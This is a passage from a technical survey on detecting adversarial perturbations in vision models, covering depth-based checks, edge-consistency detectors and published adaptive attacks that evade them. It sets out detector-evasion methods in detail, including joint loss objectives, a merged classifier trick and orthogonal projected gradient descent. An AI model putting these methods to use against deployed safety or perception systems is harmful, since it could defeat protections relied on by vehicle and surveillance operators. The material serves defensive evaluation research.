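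Most of these networks have an encoder, which condenses the image into a stack of small feature maps, and a decoder, which expands them into a full-size map with one depth value per pixel. If a depth sensor recorded the training scenes, the training loss can be the squared difference between predicted and recorded depth. Otherwise, the network can learn from video. The training program uses the predicted depth of one frame and the camera's movement to calculate where each point should appear in the next frame. If the network places a lamp post at 40 metres when it stands at 10, the calculated position is wrong and the colours there don't match. The size of this mismatch, called the reprojection error, serves as the loss.

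Depth estimated from learned cues is easier to disrupt than measured depth. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, made networks misjudge the distance of a chosen object by a factor of three to four, for example placing a car at 80 metres instead of 20. *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found that masking the pixels that matter least to the estimate defends against an iterated form of FGSM. This suggests that much of the damage comes from changes to parts of the image that the network hardly needs.

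Those attacks aimed at the depth output. The case for detection depends on what happens to depth when the attacker aims at something else, such as segmentation, which assigns a class like "road" or "car" to every pixel. Suppose one encoder feeds both a segmentation decoder and a depth decoder, and a perturbation changes the encoder's features by Δz. For small changes, both decoders are roughly linear, so their outputs change by

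Δs ≈ A · Δz,  Δd ≈ B · Δz

where the matrices A and B describe how strongly each decoder responds to each feature. The attacker wants a large Δs and computes the perturbation without using B at all. The depth map stays the same only if B · Δz happens to be close to zero, meaning that the features moved in a direction to which the depth decoder is insensitive. Such directions may well exist, and an attacker who knew about the check could search for them, but an attack that ignores depth has no particular reason to end up in one. Both tasks also depend on finding the boundaries of objects, so the two decoders probably use many of the same features.

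### Three sources of depth

This reasoning requires a shared encoder, and some depth checks do not have one. The depth map can come from three places:

- **A shared encoder.** The network under attack produces the depth map itself, through a second decoder.
- **A separate estimator.** Another network, with its own weights, estimates depth from the same image. The perturbation reaches this network too, but the attacker computed it for different weights, so it does harm only to the extent that it transfers.
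- **A sensor.** A depth camera or a LiDAR, which times reflected laser pulses, measures the distances. Editing the image file does not change them.

What a detector should look for depends on where the depth map comes from. If the depth map and the attacked output share an encoder, the designer expects the attack to corrupt both. Depth from a sensor stays correct, so the attacked output contradicts it. A separate depth estimator may or may not be fooled, depending on how well the perturbation transfers to it, so a detector that looks only for damaged depth might find nothing. A good detection rate with a shared encoder is therefore weak evidence that a detector using a sensor or a separate estimator will work.

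A separate estimator is the most convenient of the three options because it works on any image and needs no change to the model it protects. A sensor costs money and cannot help with a photograph uploaded without a depth map. A shared encoder has to be trained on both tasks, so a developer cannot simply add the check to a finished classifier.

However, the separate estimator still depends on the same camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack in which a small scratch on the lens or its cover produces a streak that shifts an object's estimated distance. This is a visible physical change, not a small perturbation of pixel values, but it could mislead every network that uses the camera. A LiDAR has its own optics, so *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) compares the LiDAR's depth map with one computed from two cameras to detect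 optical attacks on a vehicle's sensors.

Giving a model depth as an extra input does not by itself provide a check against attacks. *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2023) notes that recognition systems combining colour with sensor depth are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. It traces the weakness mainly to the colour channels and adds a separate detector for unusual inputs.

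### Matching a photograph to its recorded depth

The earliest depth check discussed here measured depth with a sensor. *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) introduced SceneProof, a system for proving that a photograph shows a real scene. The photographer records a depth map along with the picture, and a classifier based on VGG-19 judges whether the two agree. Lu and colleagues reason that anyone can edit a photograph with ordinary software, but it is hard to edit a depth map convincingly and keep it consistent with the picture.

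Lu and colleagues took genuine pairs of photographs and depth maps from recordings of living rooms and bedrooms made with a Kinect, a consumer depth camera. They made fake pairs in four ways: swapping in the depth map of another picture, inserting a rectangle from elsewhere, shifting or rescaling the depth map, and replacing it with one that a network had estimated from the photograph. *SafetyNet* lists 283,560 training pairs and 115,084 test pairs, and half of each set is genuine. The classifier accepted 97.7% of the genuine test pairs and rejected 91.8% of the fakes. It was less reliable on kinds of fake that were absent from training, rejecting 76.5% of pairs with a blank depth map and only 36.4% of heavily compressed pairs.

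Lu and colleagues then attacked the classifier with small perturbations to the depth map, not the photograph. The classifier is itself a neural network and can be fooled this way, and the share of fakes it rejected fell from 91.8% to 33.1%. A second component reduces the activity in the network's late layers to a coarse code and uses a support vector machine, a standard classification method, to recognise codes typical of attacks. Two such detectors on different layers, trained on the same kind of attack, caught 88.9% of the perturbed fakes that the classifier had accepted, but they also flagged 12.7% of the genuine pairs. About 7.4% of perturbed fakes got past both stages, compared with 6.6% of unperturbed fakes.

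SceneProof is good evidence that a network can learn to recognise a depth map that does not belong to a picture, but it provides little evidence about perturbed photographs. An attacker who changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 to fool another model leaves the layout of the scene unchanged, so the photograph may still match its depth map. To catch that attacker, a sensor-based detector would have to compare the measured depth with the output of the model under attack. SceneProof also provides little evidence about estimated depth, because it treats a depth map estimated from the photograph as a fake.

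### Crowd counting

Liu, Salzmann and Fua (2019), in *Using Depth for Pixel-Wise Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Crowd Counting*, worried that someone might tamper with pictures of a demonstration to change the estimated attendance. Counting networks usually produce a density map, whose values add up to the number of people in the image. Liu, Salzmann and Fua gave such a network a second decoder for depth and trained both decoders together, with the loss

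L = L(density) + 0.01 · L(depth)

where each term is a squared error. The extra task did not hurt the counting. On ShanghaiTechRGBD, a set of 2,193 crowd images with sensor depth, the average error fell from 4.82 people to 4.32.

Their detector compares the estimated depth Z at each pixel j with a reference depth for the same scene:

|Z(j) − Z_ref(j)| / Z_ref(j)

The detector flags a pixel if its estimated depth differs from the reference depth by more than 5% of the largest difference in the training data. The reference depth can come from a sensor or from the known geometry of the place. This suits a fixed surveillance camera, because an operator can measure the background once and keep the measurements where an attacker cannot reach them.

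The tests perturbed only one quarter of each image. The table gives results for an untargeted attack that ignores the depth decoder and is equivalent to BIM with 19 iterations and a budget of 15/255. The MICC images come from an indoor surveillance camera with a depth sensor. The Venice images show outdoor scenes, with depth worked out from the pattern on the ground.

| | ShanghaiTechRGBD | MICC | Venice |
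| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting error, clean | 4.3 | 0.5 | 21.9 |
| Counting error, attacked | 64.6 | 3.1 | 48.6 |
| Depth error, clean | 0.04 | 1.36 | 1.13 |
| Depth error, attacked | 0.14 | 7.68 | 1.76 |
| Overlap of flagged and perturbed pixels | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The depth errors are in different units across the datasets, so only the ratios are comparable. On ShanghaiTechRGBD, where a value of 1 stands for 20 metres, the average error rose from 0.8 to 2.8 metres, a factor of 3.5. It rose by a factor of 5.6 on MICC and 1.6 on Venice. This directly supports the shared-encoder argument, since the attacker targeted only the density map and the depth map also became less accurate.

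The evidence for the detector itself is weaker. The last row is the number of pixels that are both perturbed and flagged, divided by the number that are either. Rival detectors based on the network's uncertainty scored at most 0.36, 0.30 and 0.25 on the same attack. But a detector that flagged every pixel would score 0.25, because a quarter of each image is perturbed. If t is the share of perturbed pixels that the detector flags, and f the share of untouched pixels that it flags, then for a single image

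overlap = 0.25t / (0.25 + 0.75f)

An overlap of 0.58 could mean that the detector found every perturbed pixel but wrongly flagged 24% of the others, or that it made no false flags but found only 58% of the perturbed pixels. For Venice, the corresponding figures are 59% of unperturbed pixels wrongly flagged or 36% of perturbed pixels found. An operator would get a rough idea of where the tampering was. The main detection results cover only images in which a quarter of the area was perturbed, so they do not show how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a clean image.

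### Edge consistency

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that needs no reference depth map. In a street scene, the outline of a car usually coincides with a change of colour, a jump in depth and a change of class from "car" to "road". The detector measures edge consistency, or how well these three sets of edges align, and flags an image when it is unusually low.

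The network has a single encoder, ResNet-18 (a small standard model), and two decoders, one for segmentation and one for depth. The segmentation decoder was trained on 2,975 labelled street images from Cityscapes. The depth decoder was trained on 29,000 frames from KITTI, a set of recordings from a moving car, using the reprojection error.

The detector first extracts horizontal and vertical edges. For the image, the strength of an edge is the absolute difference between neighbouring pixels, averaged over the three colour channels. For depth, it is the absolute difference in inverse depth, 1/d, divided by the image's average inverse depth. Using the inverse gives more weight to nearby objects, so a step from 2 to 3 metres counts 50 times as much as a step from 50 to 60 metres. For segmentation, the edge is 1 if two neighbouring pixels belong to different classes and 0 otherwise.

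The next step compares the edge maps in pairs: image with segmentation, image with depth, and segmentation with depth. The measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which engineers commonly use to compare pictures. For two small patches with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂,

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + c′) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c′))

The small constants c and c′ keep the denominator away from zero. Identical patches score 1, and the score falls as the patches differ more in average strength or pattern. Averaging over all patches gives one score for each pair of edge maps.

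Even clean images score well below 1. On KITTI, the average was 0.21 for image and segmentation, 0.36 for image and depth, and 0.44 for segmentation and depth. Shadows, road markings and brickwork all produce edges in the image that have no counterpart in the segmentation and depth maps. The detector therefore has to look for scores below the usual range for clean images. Klingner and colleagues choose a threshold for each pair so that a set fraction of clean validation images falls below it, and flag an image if at least two of its three scores are below their thresholds. They need no perturbed images to set the thresholds, whereas Harder and colleagues trained each SpectralDefense detector on thousands.

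An extra term in the network's training loss rewards edge consistency on clean images. It raised the three average scores by only 0.01 to 0.03, but it improved detection much more at some attack strengths. Against FGSM at a strength of 8 on KITTI, for example, it raised the detection rate from 70% to 97%. A plain average of the differences between edge maps, used instead of SSIM, caught only 58%.

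### False alarms under a two-of-three vote

The vote affects the false positive rate in a way that depends on how the three tests are related. Suppose each test misfires on a share p = 5% of clean images. If the misfires are independent, the chance that at least two happen on the same image is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.0071 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.7%

If the three tests always misfire on the same images, the vote also misfires on 5% of images. The rate would be higher, at 7.5%, if exactly two tests misfired together each time, because each test misfires on 5% of images and the resulting total of 15% would be split into pairs.

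In practice, the tests' false positives are unlikely to be independent, because any two tests share an edge map. A dark, blurred photograph with weak edges, for example, would lower both scores that involve the image. It therefore matters whether the 5% false positive rate that Klingner and colleagues report is for each test or for the vote. They write that they set the thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate on clean images, and their conclusion says that 5% of clean images are wrongly classified as perturbed. Both statements most naturally describe the final decision. In that case, each test could wrongly flag more than 5% of clean images, or about 13.5% if the tests were independent. They do not state the rate they used for the individual tests.

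The 5% false-positive rate was also measured on the same images used to set the thresholds. KITTI's validation set has 200 images, so 5% is ten of them. With so few images, the rate on new ones from the same source could plausibly be about 3% to 9%. The network and detector together run at 20 frames per second, so a 5% rate would produce one false flag per second on average. Successive frames look alike, so the false flags would probably come in runs, which would make it harder to filter them out by requiring several flags in a row.

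### Detection rates against unaware attackers

Klingner and colleagues designed the detector using KITTI, then tested it on the 500 Cityscapes validation images without changing the design. The attacks in the table target only the segmentation output, not the depth output or the detector. Attack strength is the root-mean-square change in pixel value, apparently on a 0 to 255 scale, and for FGSM it equals the budget. Each entry is the percentage of perturbed images that the detector flagged at the 5% false positive rate.

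| Dataset | Strength | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| KITTI | 2 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| KITTI | 4 | 42 | 28 | 31 | 49 | 6 |
| KITTI | 8 | 97 | 74 | 71 | 96 | 12 |
| KITTI | 16 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| KITTI | 32 | 100 | 99 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
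| Cityscapes | 2 | 43 | 38 | 37 | 49 | 4 |
| Cityscapes | 4 | 100 | 86 | 85 | 99 | 11 |
| Cityscapes | 8 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| Cityscapes | 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | 32 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The detection rate is close to 100% for strong attacks and close to the false positive rate for the weakest ones. At a strength of 8, the detector missed more than a quarter of the BIM and PGD images on KITTI, so Klingner and colleagues' statement that their method reliably detects all perturbations from that strength upwards holds for Cityscapes but not for KITTI. The lower rates on KITTI may have to do with the segmentation decoder, which was trained on Cityscapes rather than KITTI.

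Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD at a strength of 4 or less can badly damage the network's output without triggering the detector. They suggest using the detector against strong perturbations and more robust training against weak ones, so that the network would need to withstand perturbations only up to a strength of about 4 to 8. As with AutoAttack and the spectral detector on ImageNet, the difficult cases are perturbations strong enough to fool the model but too weak to detect. They did not test minimal-norm attacks such as DeepFool, whose perturbations would concentrate in exactly that range.

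In the noise columns, Gaussian noise, which no attacker has optimised, triggers the detector about as often as FGSM does. Images with sensor noise still count as clean, so for a camera with noise of strength 8, the false positive rate on KITTI would be 96% rather than 5%. Whether this is a fault depends on what the detector is used for. A warning that the segmentation is unreliable may be useful to a car's planner whatever the cause, but a system that screens uploads for tampering would wrongly flag images from poor cameras.

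These rates also do not measure depth's contribution separately. If an attack corrupts the segmentation but leaves the depth map intact, the segmentation edges stop matching both the image edges and the depth edges, so two of the three scores fall and the vote flags the image. The depth map then helps by staying correct, which is the opposite of what happened in the crowd-counting network. In practice, Klingner and colleagues report that both tasks became less accurate as perturbations grew stronger. They also built versions for networks with only one of the two decoders, which compare that decoder's edges with the image edges. They report high detection rates for both.

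Two kinds of attack are likely to be harder for this detector to catch, even when the attacker doesn't know about it. The first changes only a small part of the image, which has little effect on scores averaged over the whole image. Klingner and colleagues propose running the test on separate patches to address this. The second changes an object's predicted label but keeps its outline. If an attack relabels every pixel of a truck as "bus", the segmentation edges still match those in the image and the depth map. The attacks in the table were untargeted and tended to break up the segmentation, which makes them easier for an edge test to detect.

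### Separate depth estimators

No published test appears to use an off-the-shelf depth estimator, unchanged and alone, to detect perturbations aimed at another model. The depth-only version of the edge detector protects the depth network itself, so it is not such a test.

Liu, Salzmann and Fua come nearest. In one experiment they replaced the reference depth with the output of VNL, an existing network that estimates depth from single images. For the attack in the crowd-counting table, the overlap fell from 0.58 to 0.50 on ShanghaiTechRGBD, from 0.49 to 0.46 on MICC and from 0.36 to 0.33 on Venice. VNL was evidently accurate enough to replace a sensor. But it supplied only the reference depth, and the method still detected the attack from errors made by the depth decoder inside the counting network.

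The evidence is mixed on whether a perturbation computed for a classifier would also disturb a separate depth estimator. *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2020) found that perturbations computed for one depth network did not transfer to depth networks with a different architecture. A perturbation computed for a classifier therefore seems even less likely to affect a depth estimator much. However, *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) presents a method meant to transfer between tasks. It uses no labels, so a perturbation computed on a classifier can also work against models for other tasks, and the paper includes a depth estimator among its targets.

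If an attack leaves the depth estimate intact, a detector has to compare that estimate with the output that the attack did change. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) tested this kind of comparison between separate models, although without depth. It paired object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around objects, with instance-segmentation models, which outline each object. A box and an outline count as consistent if they have the same label and overlap enough, for example by half. The method flags an image if too few of its objects are consistent. Chen and colleagues attacked one model of each pair at a time on 1,000 driving images, using PGD with 40 iterations and a maximum perturbation of 16/255.

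The perturbations transferred mainly between models with similar backbones, the backbone being the part that extracts features. An attack on an object detector with a ResNet-50 backbone cut that model's accuracy score from 30.2 to 0.18. It also cut the score of a segmentation model with the same type of backbone from 19.8 to 1.5, whereas a segmentation model with a different backbone fell only from 21.0 to 9.4. Chen and colleagues found that pairs of similar models still detected attacks better than less similar pairs, even though one attack could damage both models. The AUC was above 85% for all 30 pairs and reached 99.9% for the most similar ones. The outputs of similar models agreed more closely on clean images, and when an attack damaged both models, it damaged them in different ways.

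An off-the-shelf depth estimator would normally have a different backbone from the model it protects, which points towards the lower end of that range. The budget of 16/255 was also twice the usual 8/255, and Chen and colleagues found that detection weakened as the budget shrank. They list combining depth with segmentation as future work. A depth map contains no boxes or labels, so the detector would have to compare something else, such as edges or whether an object's apparent size fits its distance. Its false positive rate would then depend on how often an ordinary depth estimator gets those wrong on clean images.

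## The case against detection: an informed attacker can optimise against the detector

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from attacks designed without regard to the detector. Sceptics argue that these rates depend on traits of particular attacks, such as PGD's tendency to use its whole perturbation budget, rather than on a property of adversarial perturbations in general. A detector trained on images from those attacks learns to recognise those traits. An attacker who knows about the detector can optimise the perturbation both to fool the model and to make the detector classify the image as clean. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors this way in 2017 and concluded that there was no known intrinsic property that separates adversarially perturbed images from ordinary ones.

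### The joint objective

Let L(x′) be a loss that is low when the model gives x′ the label t that the attacker wants. Let D(x′) be the detector's score, shifted so that the detector flags an image when D is positive. The attacker needs an image that meets three conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,  C(x′) = t,  D(x′) < 0

The budget is easy to enforce by clipping. The other two conditions depend on complicated functions of the pixels, so attackers usually fold them into one sum:

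minimise L(x′) + λ · D(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The constant λ sets the weight of the detector term D relative to the model term L. The gradient of L + λD is ∇L + λ∇D, so the attack is ordinary PGD with one extra term in the gradient. D can be a spectral score, a statistic of neighbouring pixels or a measure of how well a depth map fits the image, provided the attacker can compute or estimate its gradient.

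Carlini and Wagner also used a version without λ. They merged the model and the detector into a single classifier G with one extra class, "adversarial". The N ordinary classes keep their raw scores Z, and the extra class gets

G(x) for class N + 1 = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 10. If D is 0.5, the extra class scores 15 and wins, meaning the detector has flagged the image. If D is −0.2, the extra class scores 8 and the image keeps its ordinary label. An attacker who makes G output t has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector, and can do so by running an existing attack on G as if it were any other classifier.

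### Why a Fourier transform is no obstacle

Each Fourier coefficient F(l, k) is a sum of pixel values multiplied by fixed numbers. A network layer does the same before it applies its non-linear step, so gradients pass through a Fourier transform as easily as through a layer. Taking the magnitude is not linear, but it is smooth wherever the magnitude is not zero. Its derivative with respect to one pixel is

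∂|F(l, k)| / ∂X(m, n) = cos( 2π(lm + kn)/N + φ(l, k) )

where φ(l, k) is the phase of that wave in the image. To weaken a wave, the attacker subtracts a faint copy with the same spacing and the same crests.

The input-image version of SpectralDefense multiplies each magnitude by a weight w(l, k) and adds up the results. For one colour channel, the gradient of its score is therefore

Σₗ Σₖ w(l, k) · cos( 2π(lm + kn)/N + φ(l, k) )

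This is an inverse Fourier transform of the weights, combined with the image's phases, and computing it takes about as long as running the detector. Because the detector is simple, running it and attacking it both take little computation. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues probably applies to this weighted sum too.

One of the ten defences Carlini and Wagner tested used a simpler linear transform. It blurred each image by averaging every 3-by-3 block of pixels before classification. This undid 80% of the attacks computed without taking the blur into account. But a blur is one more convolutional layer, so they could attack the blur and the network together. The perturbations they needed were on average no larger than for the network alone.

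Some detectors include steps without a useful gradient, such as the random forests that Lorenz and colleagues mostly used, whose output jumps from one value to another as the input changes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard workaround, in which the attacker runs the real component to compute the output but substitutes a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Attackers can also estimate a gradient by making small changes to the image and observing how the score changes.

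### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner took their ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose detection. They rebuilt seven of them because the developers had not released their code, even on request. Six of the ten worked much worse than advertised even against an attacker unaware of them. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

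They measured robustness by the average L2 size of the smallest perturbation that fooled both the model and the detector. These are some of the results:

| What the detector does | Images | Size without detector | Size with detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds an "adversarial" class to the model | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Uses a separate network on the image | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Uses a network on the model's hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
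| Measures how near the image lies to training images in the last hidden layer | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Switches off random parts of the model and checks whether its answer is stable | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |

People may start to notice a perturbation of 3.81 on a handwritten digit, but on CIFAR-10 the perturbations used against every detector were imperceptible to them. The nearness test failed on CIFAR-10 even without an adaptive attack, because 80% of perturbed images were closer to the training images of their new class than the original images were to the training images of their own class.

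Frequency-based detectors have most in common with a group of detectors that used principal component analysis, a linear transform that re-expresses an image as a sum of components, ordered by how much the training images vary along each. Perturbed images of digits have unusually large weights on the last components, where clean digits have almost none. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the black border around each digit. The last components consist mostly of border pixels, which are nearly always zero in clean digits but which ordinary attacks change slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between clean and perturbed images. Even on digits, an attacker could leave the last components untouched and still fool the model. Frequency-based detectors also rely on parts of the transformed image where clean images have little energy, although the weak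 high frequencies in photographs are not caused by an artefact like the border.

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the randomised detector using the merged classifier G, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Its uncertainty score varied over several orders of magnitude, so no single setting of the attack worked throughout the search. Had they stopped there, they would have reported a fairly strong defence. Instead, they fixed the random choices in several copies of the network and looked for an image that all the copies would mislabel in the same way. This succeeded 98% of the time.

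They therefore ask developers for more than a high detection rate. Developers should test a new detector against a strong iterative attack, not only FGSM. They should also build a differentiable objective that covers both the model and the detector, and show that attacks that optimise it fail. They should report true and false positive rates together, including the true positive rate at 1% false positives, test on more than handwritten digits, and release their code.

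### Thirteen defences in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, including both detectors and more robust classifiers, and circumvented all of them. One used a sparse Fourier transform. They needed no new techniques. They think the developers had the right tools for testing their defences but used them poorly, often by reusing an attack designed for an earlier defence.

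One of the detectors, from a 2019 paper called *The Odds are Odd*, illustrates the problem. It adds random noise δ to an image and checks whether the model's raw scores shift towards another class. If y is the predicted class and i is any other class, the detector computes

average over δ of [ Z(x + δ)ᵢ − Z(x + δ)ᵧ ] + [ Z(x)ᵧ − Z(x)ᵢ ]

and flags the image if the total is too high for any i. The first part is large when noise easily changes the model's answer, and the second is large when the model is very confident. PGD makes the model unusually confident, which raises the second part. A minimal-norm attack leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer, which raises the first. The detector therefore catches both kinds of attack, but only because neither tries to make the model about as confident as it is on a clean image.

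Tramèr and colleagues did exactly that. They picked a clean image xₜ from the target class and used PGD to minimise

‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖²

so that the model's raw scores for the perturbed image matched its scores for a real one. The developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under this attack, the rate fell to 17%, or to 10% for a version with ten sources of noise. When the attack also averaged its objective over many random draws of the noise, the detector caught nothing, while the attack always fooled the classifier. The developers had themselves tried averaging over noise, but with the usual PGD objective, which still produced overconfident predictions. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently built a similar attack and cut the true positive rate to 2.2% or less at a false positive rate of 5%.

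Tramèr and colleagues draw practical rules from the thirteen cases. An attack should cover the whole defence, including any preprocessing, but concentrate on the components that matter. Its loss should be easy to optimise and consistent, meaning that a better loss value always brings the attack closer to success. The tester should try several optimisers, including some that use only the model's outputs, and start with the simplest attack that might work. If a defence uses adversarial training, the attack used in training must also be strong. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. This sets a demanding standard for defenders, since a failed attack may only mean that the tester chose the wrong one.

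### Orthogonal projected gradient descent

A year later, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues described a more general way to handle two objectives at once. They start from the problem that minimising the summed loss can favour a failed attack over a successful one. Suppose the attack succeeds when both L and D are below zero. An image with L = 1 and D = −4 has a sum of −3 but fails, because the model still gives the right answer. An image with L = −0.5 and D = −0.5 succeeds, even though its sum is higher, at −1. They call this problem perturbation waste, because the attack uses part of its perturbation budget to push the detector's score far lower than necessary.

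The choice of λ causes further trouble. Take an image with only two pixels, where the gradient of L is a = (3, 1) and the gradient of D is b = (−1, 2). A small step of size α against the summed gradient a + λb changes the two losses by about

change in L = −α(10 − λ),  change in D = −α(5λ − 1)

The model's loss and the detector's score both fall as long as λ is between 0.2 and 10. But if b were (−3, 0), pointing almost directly against a, both would fall only for λ between 1 and about 1.11. A lower λ would raise the detector's score, and a higher one would raise the model's loss. The gradients also change at every step, so a value of λ that works at the start may stall the attack later.

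One remedy, selective gradient descent, replaces the sum with one loss at a time. The attack follows the gradient of L while the model gives a label other than t, and the gradient of D once the label is t, so it never works on a condition it has already met. It can still go back and forth, because a step that fools the model may undo the previous step against the detector.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent removes this conflict, at least for small steps. Before each step it subtracts from one gradient the part that lies along the other. With the original gradients, a = (3, 1) and b = (−1, 2), the products are a·b = −1 and b·b = 5, so the step against the model follows

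a − (a·b / b·b) · b = (3, 1) + 0.2 · (−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4)

This direction is at right angles to b, since 2.8 · (−1) + 1.4 · 2 = 0, so a small step along it leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. An unprojected step would have raised that score by α. The projected step lowers L by 9.8α, only slightly less than the 10α without projection. On steps against the detector, the attack instead follows (−0.7, 2.1), which is at right angles to a. The formula printed in the paper has the projection the wrong way round and would only lengthen a to (3.3, 1.1), but the accompanying text describes the orthogonal version.

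If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the projection would be zero and the attack could not progress. That could easily happen with two pixels, but with thousands there is nearly always a direction that helps the attack against one part of the defence without hurting it against the other.

### Four detectors evaded

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the method on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. Two examine the image's fine structure. Tian and colleagues' detector uses wavelets, and Liu and colleagues' detector uses steganalysis, based on differences between neighbouring pixels. The other two use the model's internal activations. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on them. The Honeypot defence plants weaknesses in the model during training and looks for the activations that appear when an attack exploits one.

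The table gives the success rate of the better attack, selective or orthogonal. An attack succeeds if the model gives the image a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector does not flag it. Bryniarski and colleagues ran only the orthogonal attack on the steganalysis detector, which processes just one image per second. The budget of 0.031 is about 8/255, and 0.01 is about a third of that.

| Detector | Images | Attack success in earlier tests | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 0.031, 5% false positives | ε = 0.031, 50% false positives |
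| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Wavelet | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

At the larger budget and a 5% false positive rate, every attacked image fooled the model and none set off the detector, hence the headline result of 0% accuracy at 0% detection. The detectors did somewhat better when they could flag half of all clean images, but Bryniarski and colleagues include that setting only as an extreme. Dense Layer Analysis was also still somewhat useful at the smaller budget, where one attack in six failed.

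Liu and colleagues' main argument is that hand-designed counts leave an attacker without a gradient to follow, and the steganalysis result directly addresses it. A count of whole-number differences doesn't change when a pixel changes very slightly, so Bryniarski and colleagues replaced each count with the sum of the actual differences in that bin, divided by the bin's value. This is close to the count but changes smoothly with the pixels. They then used its gradients to attack the original features. However, they fed the features to a small neural network instead of Liu and colleagues' ensemble of linear discriminants, and they did not test the larger feature set. The experiment shows that the smaller feature set does not protect a detector, but it is weaker evidence about the exact system Liu and colleagues built.

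### From a detector to a classifier

These results concern particular detectors, so a defender can hope that the next one will withstand attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for doubt. Tramèr proves that anyone with a detector robust to every perturbation of size ε could use it to build a classifier robust to every perturbation of size ε/2, though the classifier might be too slow to run.

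Treat the model and its detector as one system f that returns either a label or "reject". Call f robust for a clean image x with true label y if it meets two conditions:

- f(x) = y, so the system accepts the clean image and labels it correctly.
- For every image within distance ε of x, f returns either y or "reject".

We can use f to build a classifier h that never rejects an image. Given an image x̂, h runs f and returns its label if there is one. If f rejects x̂, h searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and returns the label f gives it. If there is none, h guesses.

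To see that this works, suppose f is robust for x and an attacker has moved x to some x̂ at a distance of at most ε/2. If f accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search cannot come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

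so the label of x′ must also be y. Either way, h returns y. The argument applies to each image separately, so h is robust at ε/2 on at least as large a share of images as f is at ε.

The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The proof works for any true distance measure, including L2 and L∞. It does not cover adversarial patches, because they are usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, and that measure does not obey the triangle inequality.

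Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any image that lies within ε/2 of an image the classifier labels differently. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to every image within ε/2 of the result, including the midpoint between the result and x. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the robust classifier must label it correctly, which is a contradiction. The drawback is that the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

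### What the reduction implies for strong claims

The reduction leaves open the possibility of robust detection. People recognise objects in slightly perturbed images, so robust classification is presumably possible too, and the reduction yields only a slow classifier, which is a weaker result than a fast one. Tramèr's argument is that very strong detection is implausible given what is known about classification. The classifier h needs no extra training data, only more computation on each image, and nobody knows how to turn extra computation at that stage into large gains in robustness. The available evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. A claim of very strong detection therefore implies a breakthrough in classification, and deserves as much scrutiny as a direct claim of one.

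To compare the two, Tramèr converts a detector's published error rates into a lower bound on its robust accuracy:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + miss rate + model's error on clean images)

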